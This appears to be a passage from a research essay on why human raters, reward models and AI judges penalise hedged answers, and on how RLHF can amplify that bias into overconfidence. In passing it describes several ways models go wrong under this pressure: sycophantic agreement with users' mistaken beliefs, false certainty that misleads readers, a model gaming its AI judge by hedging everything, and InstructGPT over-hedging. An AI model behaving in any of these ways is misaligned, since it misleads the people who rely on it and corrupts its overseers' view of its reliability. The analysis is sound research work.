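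People also disagree about what a hedge means. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that when crowdworkers scored hedged phrases from 0 to 100, their scores for the same phrase varied substantially. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%. So the 11 of 25 people who relied on "I think it's" may have had a different probability in mind from the other 14, or may have been willing to take a bigger risk.

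In the later rounds, new participants also saw the agent's full answer and learned whether each decision had been right. When the agent used hedges only for wrong answers and strengtheners only for right ones, people made the right decision 97% of the time. When it gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 questions, people were right only 86% of the time even after its wording became accurate again. When it instead gave five right answers with hedges, people later recovered to 98%. Raters without an answer key don't get this feedback, so they can't learn how well a particular model's hedges predict its errors.

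In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou repeated the first version of the game with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. In English, people relied on strengtheners 66% of the time, well below the earlier 89%. They did so 55% of the time in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. People again relied more on strong wording than on moderate or weak wording.

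The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt in Japanese, and people seem to allow for that. Ratings collected in one language may therefore poorly predict how people would rate the same hedge in another.

### Errors that sound sure

An earlier study looked at tone instead of single phrases. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, had five models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, and a third set of answers came without such an instruction. One group of crowdworkers then rated the answers for quality, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. Hosking and colleagues checked some of the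 answers themselves. These are the shares that contained a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | According to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had about three times as many errors as the assertive ones, although the checks suggested they had half as many. They caught at most about one in eleven errors in the assertive answers, even though they were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They were paid £0.60 per pair of answers and earned a median of about £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

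The experts checked few answers. The percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference in real error rates could be due to chance. But chance doesn't easily explain why the crowdworkers missed so many errors in assertive answers.

Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings, and the cautious answers got the lowest scores. But raters had good reasons other than uncertainty to mark the cautious answers down, because the instruction that produced them also made them worse. It told models to respond as if they were unfamiliar with the topic, and they followed it literally. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin. The share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding refusals, Hosking and colleagues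 judged that 14.6% of the cautious answers were off topic or contained irrelevant material, against 5.3% of the assertive ones.

The caution also didn't reflect how much a model knew, because the model was playing a role. So the study doesn't show how raters treat hedges that warn of a real risk of error, but it does show that they overlook errors in confident answers. If raters miss false claims made in an assertive tone, training will reward that tone even if they don't object to honest doubt.

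*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a cleaner method. It changed only individual words in models' explanations, such as "might" to "definitely", and assigned the tones at random, so a confident explanation was no more likely to be right than a hedged one. People still noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident.

### Asking people for a probability

More recent studies confirm that people trust hedged answers less. They don't support the idea that people recognize only two levels of certainty.

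The clearest evidence that people distinguish more than two levels of confidence comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was right. In the main experiment, 179 people each judged 40 answers, each beginning with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The three openings led to three clearly different levels of confidence for all three models tested. The experiment used only three openings, so it couldn't show whether people distinguish more levels. It also measured only whether people thought an answer was right, and a person can doubt an answer more without thinking it a worse answer.

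Another 122 people judged answers in the models' own wording and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, their confidence was higher for the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the wording didn't convey.

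To see whether better wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the main experiment, keeping only the judgments where the opening happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

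People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is A", but long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater comparing a long hedged answer with a short plain one may therefore respond to the length as well as the hedge.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested how 404 people responded to a fictional AI search engine that answered medical questions. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. This fits the advice studies, in which the same kind of opening lowered ratings of human advisers.

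### When less trust is better

Lower trust is often the right response to a hedge. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read the record of a puzzle in which an AI worker had to place the piece that a helper described. They then judged whether the worker's latest move was correct:

| Worker's message | Perceived correctness (0 to 100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
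| Generic | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| More detailed | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| Hedged only when the model was uncertain | 61.5 | 50.2% |

Only 36% of the pieces in the study's puzzles were placed correctly. People who read hedged messages were still too trusting, but less so than the others. If we treat the average ratings as probabilities, the expected Brier loss is 0.36 × 0.64 + (0.776 − 0.36)², or 0.40, for the generic message and 0.27 for the hedged one. The hedged message leaves people with more accurate beliefs, but they think the move is less likely to be correct. A rater who prefers the answer that seems more likely to be correct would therefore choose the generic message, and training on that choice would teach the model to mislead people.

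The last row is less encouraging. Hedges worked less well when they were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, which is all an honest model has to go by.

In a 2025 word-game experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, a medium level of expressed uncertainty did better than high and low levels on every measure, however accurate the AI was. If that result applies to rating, raters might reward "fairly sure" over both "certain" and "very unsure". A model would then learn to use the same moderate hedge everywhere, which is no more informative than always sounding certain.

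### What a percentage means to people

Most of these studies expressed uncertainty in words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) also tested percentages, with 5,151 participants. Each participant saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a statement in words, information about sources, or nothing extra. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. For medical questions, people were skeptical whichever indicator they saw.

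Interviews with eight users suggest one reason the effects were small. The users all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

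So a rater who understands probabilities may still misread "70%". If they think it means that 30% of the answer is false, they have a good reason to prefer an answer without a number. "70% A, 30% B" is harder to misread this way because it assigns each number to a possible answer, but Warren and colleagues tested a single confidence figure for a whole response, not this format.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the effects of the indicators disappeared. This differs from what people say they would do. One interviewee said they would be "very mad" about a wrong answer given with high confidence and would probably stop using AI. If raters with an answer key behave like the participants in the experiment, they will rate a wrong answer the same whether it came with a warning or was stated confidently. Training a model on their ratings would then do little to reward honest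 reports of confidence.

None of these experiments gave raters plain, hedged and numeric versions of the same answer and asked which was best. *MetaFaith* (2025) comes close, since its raters compared two versions of an assistant that expressed uncertainty differently, but it instructed them to choose the version that conveyed its uncertainty better. Ordinary raters get no such instruction. A direct test would keep the content and length of the answers the same, and ask raters which answer they prefer and how likely they think each one is to be right. The second question would distinguish raters who prefer the plain version only because they were misled about its accuracy from those who believe both versions equally but dislike something about the hedge itself.

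## How does a small rater bias grow during training?

In the public datasets, raters chose texts with a hedge 47% of the time, close to an even split. A model trained on their choices can still end up hedging far less than before, because training pushes it toward whatever earns the most reward instead of reproducing the raters' proportions.

### From 46% to 4%

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, and choose the hedged answer 46% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices with β = 1 scores the hedged answers about 0.16 lower, because ln(0.46/0.54) ≈ −0.16.

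The penalty that keeps the language model close to the original usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become and averages it over the trained model's answers. The training algorithm multiplies the divergence by a number called the KL coefficient, k, and subtracts the result from the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard solution to this trade-off between reward and drift, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

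original probability × e^(reward/k)

A reward gap of −0.16 therefore multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(−0.16/k). If k is 0.05, this is e^(−3.2), or about 0.04. A model that used to hedge in half of its answers would now hedge in 4% of them.

The factor of 0.04 is also the raters' odds, 0.46/0.54, raised to the 20th power. It is as if 20 raters voted on each pair and only unanimous votes counted. Other coefficients give very different results:

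| KL coefficient | Odds of hedging multiplied by | Share of hedged answers, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |

The model matches the raters' split only when the coefficient k is 1. A lower coefficient usefully amplifies the raters' preference for accurate and clear answers, but it amplifies their biases just as much. The penalty for removing hedges is also small. At k = 0.05, cutting the share of hedged answers from 50% to 4% raises the average reward by 0.07 and adds less than 0.03 in penalty. Even if raters chose hedged answers 49% of the time, the odds of hedging would fall by more than half.

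### What the calculation leaves out

The 4% figure is calculated by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues make the same assumptions and acknowledge that real systems only approximate them.

The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by it. Halving all the rewards before training would leave the odds of hedging at 20% of their starting value instead of 4%.

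The calculation also assumes that hedged and plain answers are equally good apart from the hedge. At a low coefficient, training favors whichever group contains the highest scores, so a small difference in spread can matter more than a difference in average. Suppose rewards follow a bell curve and plain answers have a variance of 1. If hedged answers had a variance of 1.016, their few extra high scores would cancel the whole effect of the −0.16 gap at k = 0.05. But at that optimum the average answer would score 20 standard deviations above the original model's average, which no real training run achieves. A run that stops early behaves roughly like one with a higher coefficient, so 4% is better read as a sign that training pushes strongly against hedging than as a forecast.

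Counting wins can also mislead. Suppose raters prefer the plain answer by 54 to 46 in 19 of every 20 pairs, but prefer the hedged one by 97 to 3 in the twentieth, perhaps because the plain answer there is recklessly overconfident. Hedged answers then win fewer than half of all comparisons, but the reward model gives them a slightly higher average score, because a lopsided result implies a much larger gap in reward than a narrow one.

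Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behavior using sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers made the winner more likely to agree with the user on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely to agree on the rest. So the sign of the gap in average reward predicts which way behavior moves, at least under this kind of selection.

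### How reward models score hedges

Zhou and colleagues used a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant released in 2023 to score replies to questions about capital cities, then averaged the scores for each kind of wording. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. But the replies were only openings such as "I think it's", whereas reward models normally score complete answers.

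Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models on complete answers. The questions had known answers and came from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, exam subjects, general knowledge and a mix of reasoning tasks. Each answer had a direct version, "The answer is...", and a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model should rank a direct right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

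None of the five reward models did this reliably. When the right answer contained the hedge and the wrong one didn't, the models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The last two columns give results for MMLU, the benchmark of exam subjects:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost, all benchmarks (points) | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
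|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 46% | 38% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 31% | 3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 56% | 6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 57% | 28% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 46% | 2% |

The first row shows the model that Zhou and colleagues tested. It lost the least accuracy, but its accuracy had little room to fall because it did no better than chance on ordinary answers to school math problems. The last row shows the model that led a public ranking of reward models at the time. On MMLU, it scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one more than half the time.

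The bias wasn't universal. On questions with especially plausible wrong answers, the AllenAI model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version 63% of the time.

Stated confidence ratings also affect reward models' scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from a standard test set and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer. They chose the number at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When the two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the one with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer had the higher number, the models scored it above the better answer much more often than they did without the numbers. Leng and colleagues conclude that this bias may explain why models become overconfident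 after RLHF.

But a reward model can show a consistent preference even when its bias is small. It compares two scores, so a gap of just 0.16 makes it favor the plain version of otherwise identical answers every time, while raters would do so only 54% of the time. Tests in which the better answer contains the hedge or the low number are more informative, because the bias has to outweigh a real difference in quality.

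### How much of the bias comes from raters?

Raters can't have directly caused everything that Leng and colleagues found. The data for training reward models generally contain no confidence scores, so raters couldn't reward a score of 8 over a score of 2. The reward models must have generalized a preference they had learned from other text.

The OpenAssistant model also greatly amplifies the bias in its training data. Raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones in those data, which justifies a reward gap of at most 0.2. Zhou and colleagues measured a gap of 5.89, though some of the excess may be due to the incomplete replies they used.

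Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest about the same, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models tended to favor features that people slightly disliked. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

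The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a preference about as slight as the one in the 46% example. But on the rewritten pairs for jargon and for vagueness, the reward models ranked the answers differently from most people more than half the time. A reward model that had only learned the majority's preferences would differ from them less often.

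Different people judged the rewritten pairs and the training data, and their preferences about jargon differed, which may explain part of the mismatch. Vagueness is better evidence that some bias arises while the reward model is learning, and not only in the ratings, because its correlation with people's choices was about the same in both sets.

However, hedging wasn't one of the five features, and the reward models favored vague answers, which seems to conflict with a bias against hedging. But the vague answers in this study made many broad claims without expressing any doubt, so a reward model could mark down "I think it was 1924" and still reward a series of confident generalities.

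Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, attribute sycophancy to the preferences in the data rather than to a failure of reward modeling. But they assume a reward model that fits those preferences as well as possible, so their analysis can't show how much bias a real reward model adds.

A reward model may exaggerate raters' dislike of hedges because hedges are evidence of error. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their certainty, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, while answers with hedges were right 32% of the time. A reward model that can't check an answer could therefore predict raters' choices better by treating a hedge as a sign of a mistake. This stops working once the language model is trained on the reward, because it can drop the hedge without correcting the mistake.

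### AI judges

AI feedback is now the default, so a bias against hedges can also come from the model that compares the answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how five AI judges marked answers as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Adding hedges to GPT-4's correct answers reduced the share that Llama 3 8B accepted from 95% to 48%, and the share that GPT-4o accepted from 93% to 74%. The share that GPT-4 Turbo accepted rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

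People did the same task on 100 questions, and hedging barely affected their accuracy, which was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Human raters may still be biased, because these participants were given the right answer and only had to say whether the reply matched it, while raters usually have no answer key and choose the reply they like better.

In another test, Llama 3 70B judged answers from GPT-4o against answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced its win rate to 22.8%. A developer who used this judge to choose training data would teach a model to avoid hedging, even if no person objected to hedges.

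Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, and all five are now old, so the latest ones may do better. But other biases have persisted in somewhat newer judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including one toward assertive wording, and found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several of them.

AI judges can also amplify a preference that they share with people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content and preferred the version with formatting such as headings and lists 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A reward model trained on the human choices would learn a reward gap between the two versions of ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28, while one trained on the most extreme judge's choices would learn a gap of ln(0.97/0.03),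 or 3.5. An AI judge that consistently picks the version that a narrow majority of people prefer enlarges the bias before the language model's own training begins. If AI judges treat hedges the same way, a 54 to 46 preference among people could become nearly unanimous in the training data.

Some developers penalize hedges on purpose, so a shortage of hedges in a trained model doesn't prove that its raters were biased. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance that grows with the length of the description. This is a reasonable precaution against a model gaming its AI judge by hedging everything.

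### Confidence before and after RLHF

If training amplifies a bias against doubt, models should sound more certain after RLHF than before. Zhou and colleagues found this in older models. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version fine-tuned on example answers both used more hedges than strengtheners (expressions of certainty), while the RLHF version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but it could have come from either RLHF or the fine-tuning before it.

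Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The models used much of the scale before RLHF, but mostly gave scores near the top afterwards.

Higher confidence doesn't always mean worse calibration. To measure calibration error, Leng and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Their results after ordinary RLHF were mixed, although they summarize them as a deterioration. The error fell in nine of 12 comparisons for Llama 3 8B, but rose in five of six for Mistral 7B when it answered without reasoning first.

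The largest improvement, on school math problems, shows how this can happen. When Llama 3 reasoned step by step, RLHF raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% after. The model became better calibrated by getting more answers right, but its stated confidence remained uninformative.

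Training on questions that a program can check wouldn't necessarily correct overconfidence learned in preference training. As *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) explains, a reward that depends only on whether the answer is right is the same at every level of stated confidence. It therefore pushes a model toward neither overconfidence nor underconfidence.

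The strongest evidence against automatic amplification comes from Lamparth and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 600 steps with the Skywork Llama reward model, whose accuracy fell by 27.1 points because of hedges in Fein and colleagues' test. At their KL coefficient of only 0.02, the formula predicts that even a gap of 0.16 would almost eliminate hedging, but the model's stated confidence stayed at its starting level.

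Several things could explain this. The run may have ended far from the optimum. The starting model had already been through instruction training, so it may already have expressed little doubt. Stated confidence is also a different measure from the use of hedges, and a reward model can change only what the language model produces during training. If few training prompts led to statements of confidence, the bias would have had little effect on stated confidence.

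Confidence did rise when Lamparth and colleagues added a penalty for long answers. The model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became overconfident and got fewer trivia questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that blocking one way to earn reward redirects training toward others, here toward sounding sure. A length penalty also lowers the reward for hedging, because hedges add words. The milder of their two settings subtracted 4 units of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), so a ten-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowers the reward by 0.4, more than twice the 0.16 in the worked example.

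The model in this experiment is very small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to the large models most people use. The experiment does show that knowing the reward model is biased isn't enough to predict how confident the trained model will sound, because the rest of the training setup can limit the bias or let it grow.

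## Is coarse representation the cause, or does something else explain the ratings?

In the public datasets, raters chose hedged texts slightly less often than other texts, and training can turn a slight preference into a strong one. One possible cause is coarse representation. If raters distinguish only a few levels of probability, a model gets no extra reward for stating 70% when 70% is correct. There are at least five other possible causes. Raters may reasonably infer that a source that hedges knows less, or they may just want an answer they can use. They may be following instructions to value confidence, or doubt. Their preferences may be too unstable to mean much. And asking raters to choose between two answers can favor false certainty even if every rater judges perfectly. Teaching probability might help raters who think coarsely, but it wouldn't correct false certainty caused by the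 choice format.

### False certainty without a biased rater

In the 70/30 case, consider a rater who knows the right answer and always picks the reply with the lower Brier loss. If this rater reads a plain "A" as certainty, they will choose it over "70% A, 30% B" whenever A is right, which is 70% of the time. Between any two replies, they will choose the one that gives the right answer a higher probability.

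The reward model doesn't know which questions will come out A, so it has to give each reply one score for both cases. Call the score of "A" minus the score of "70% A, 30% B" d, and the logistic function σ. The average training loss is then

−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.7. That gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favor of the plain reply, although the honest reply has the lower expected loss.

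The choices don't record by how much a reply wins, so the plain reply's lead of 0.85 in reward doesn't depend on how much worse it is than the honest one. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, five annotators read a plain statement as 78% certain on average. If raters read "A" that way, its expected loss is 0.216, only slightly worse than the honest reply's 0.21, but it has the same lead in reward.

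Adding a third reply, "50% A, 50% B", makes the problem clearer. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are these:

| Reply | Comparisons won | Reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A", read as 100% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| "70% A, 30% B" | 50% | 0 | 0.21 |
| "50% A, 50% B" | 30% | −0.58 | 0.25 |

The least accurate reply gets the highest reward. With more replies, the one giving A the highest probability still gets the highest reward when A is more likely than not, and the one giving A the lowest probability does when A is unlikely. Training on these choices pushes a model toward 100% or 0%, as if its raters recognized only "true" and "false", even though none of them represented probabilities that coarsely.

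This is a case of a general result about hidden context, the term Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects a choice but isn't available to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is the correct answer. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons of random pairs ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. Borda count is named after an 18th-century voting rule, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even though the few who need the grant lose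 far more than the others gain. The questions where B is right in the 70/30 case correspond to those few students.

The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average quality if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Probabilistic answers violate this condition by design, because the loss of the plain reply is either 0 or 1, while the loss of "70% A, 30% B" varies only between 0.09 and 0.49.

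A better algorithm can't recover the margins from the choices alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. For example, if the loss were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, instead of the Brier loss, the expected loss would still be 0.30 for "A" but would be 0.42 for "70% A, 30% B", so the plain reply would be better. Yet a rater using this loss would make the same choice on every question as one using the Brier score.

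Some evidence suggests that people can report margins. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. A full explanation of data structures was worth 6.34 when the alternative was the error message "#NAME?", while a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The first model had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of number it had to predict, but the result suggests that the amounts aren't just noise. Other datasets record margins less directly. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, annotators rank answers by strength of preference.

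The format explanation works only if raters know the answer or think they do. A rater who accepts the 70% and knows nothing more expects a lower loss from the honest reply and always picks it. Raters who judge by expected Brier loss pick the reply whose number is closer to their own confidence, so they prefer the plain "A" once they are more than 85% sure of it. Careful fact-checking, which developers want from raters, can make this problem worse because it can raise their confidence above 85%.

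The format can't fully explain the public data, though, because it always favors one end of the scale. Strengtheners should do best and hedges worst if most answers are right, and the order should reverse if most are wrong. Zhou and colleagues had expected a preference for strengtheners, but raters liked plain texts best. This ranking is only weak evidence against the format explanation, since the comparisons involved different pairs of texts.

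### Good reasons to mark down a hedge

A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by other signs, such as hedging. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, models' hedged answers were wrong more often than their confident ones, so it is sensible for such a rater to choose "A" over "I think it's B".

The argument is much weaker when both replies give the same answer. If "I think it's A" is a reason to doubt A, that doubt applies equally to the reply that just says "A". A rater could still prefer the plain reply by assuming that the writer who sounds sure has better evidence. That assumption is reasonable when two strangers wrote the replies, but not when one model wrote both.

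People seem to draw inferences about the source instead of just disliking uncertainty. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, reports that most people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting, and that they trust a weather forecast less when it gives a single number instead of a range. The review also describes an experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wide range that contained it. When Teigen asked another group which of the two they would be more skeptical about, that group also picked the precise estimate. So raters who look for the better answer and raters who look for errors may disagree about the same pair of answers.

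Raters may prefer useful answers without inferring anything about the source. Someone may believe "A" and "I think it's A" equally but prefer the first because it is shorter and easier to act on. This explanation fits the order in the public data better than the others do, since "I'm sure" and "I think" both add words without adding to the answer. But it doesn't explain why raters would mark down "70% A, 30% B", which contains more information than "A", unless they have no use for that information.

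Instructions can push ratings in either direction. OpenAI told the labelers for InstructGPT to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the model sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. OpenAI's researchers suspect that labelers tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same. They didn't test this or count how often the model over-hedged, and Zhou and colleagues found more strengtheners than hedges in an RLHF model from the same family. If the researchers are right, a dislike of hedges isn't a fixed trait of raters. Comparisons between datasets should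 start by checking what the raters were asked to do.

### Do raters have a stable preference at all?

Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, another annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0. For prompts with equivalent meanings, about one in six pairs of ratings by the same person differed by more than 30 points.

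In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts.

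None of these ratings involved probabilities. If raters are equally inconsistent about hedges, their random choices would make an existing preference look weaker but wouldn't create one. Suppose half of all choices are coin flips and hedged texts win 47% overall. Hedged texts must then have won only 44% of the other half, since 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 44% = 47%. Inconsistency could produce a penalty only if it favored unhedged texts, as it favored leniency in the harm ratings, and nobody has tested whether it does.

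Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on the next page. Four times, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. In 91% of these cases they didn't object.

In one case, a participant read two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the hedged one, which began by saying there were "several possible explanations". The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". This praise is not good evidence of a preference for certainty, because the participant had chosen the hedged answer.

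The study is better evidence about how people explain their choices than about how they make them. The switch came after people had chosen, so their original choices may have been sound. Some also gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switching. But if people can defend a choice they never made, researchers can't learn why raters mark down hedged answers just by asking them.

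Wu also trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. For the smaller of two models, reversing the clearest choices changed its preference on 23% of test pairs, and reversing the closest choices changed it on 40%. Two replies that differ only in a hedge are usually a close choice, so labels on such pairs may be the least stable and the most damaging when wrong. Reversing 30% of labels at random also made this model favor long answers more, raising the correlation between length and reward from 0.16 to 0.29. Hedges add words, so random label errors should, if anything, slightly help hedged answers.

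A shared mood or strain would be a more plausible source of bias, because it could push many raters in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. If stress affects 20% of ratings and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the overall share of choices going to these answers rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. Collecting more ratings would not remove this shift. Starting from an even split, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, as large as the shortfall for hedged texts in the public data.

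So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that would check whether raters' preferences drift over a work session or after many distressing prompts, while controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. They have no rater data yet, and their predictions are about emotional tone, not probabilities. The same audit could easily cover hedged answers too. If tired raters avoid answers that take more thought, the penalty for hedging should grow toward the end of a session.

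### What makes a probability "wrong"?

*Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) is the closest test of how people rate stated probabilities. In one experiment, 112 Americans read about a student's prediction for a football game. Some read that University A had a 70% chance of winning, and others read the equivalent prediction that University B had a 30% chance. University B won. Of those who had read about A's chances, 52% called the prediction wrong, compared with 21% of those who had read about B's.

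Another experiment used a student vote and included both outcomes. These are the average ratings from 1 (extremely inaccurate) to 7 (extremely accurate):

| Prediction | The proposal passed | The proposal failed |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance that it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance that it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |

No single coarse rule explains all four numbers. People who round a 70% chance of passing up to "it will pass" and a 30% chance of failing down to "it won't fail" should rate the two predictions alike. People who keep only the gist, that the proposal may pass or may fail, should rate the 30% prediction higher when the proposal fails than when it passes, but its rating was nearly the same either way. People seem to consider both the outcome a prediction mentions and its probability. In the second row, these have opposite effects on the rating because the prediction mentions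 failure but gives it a low probability.

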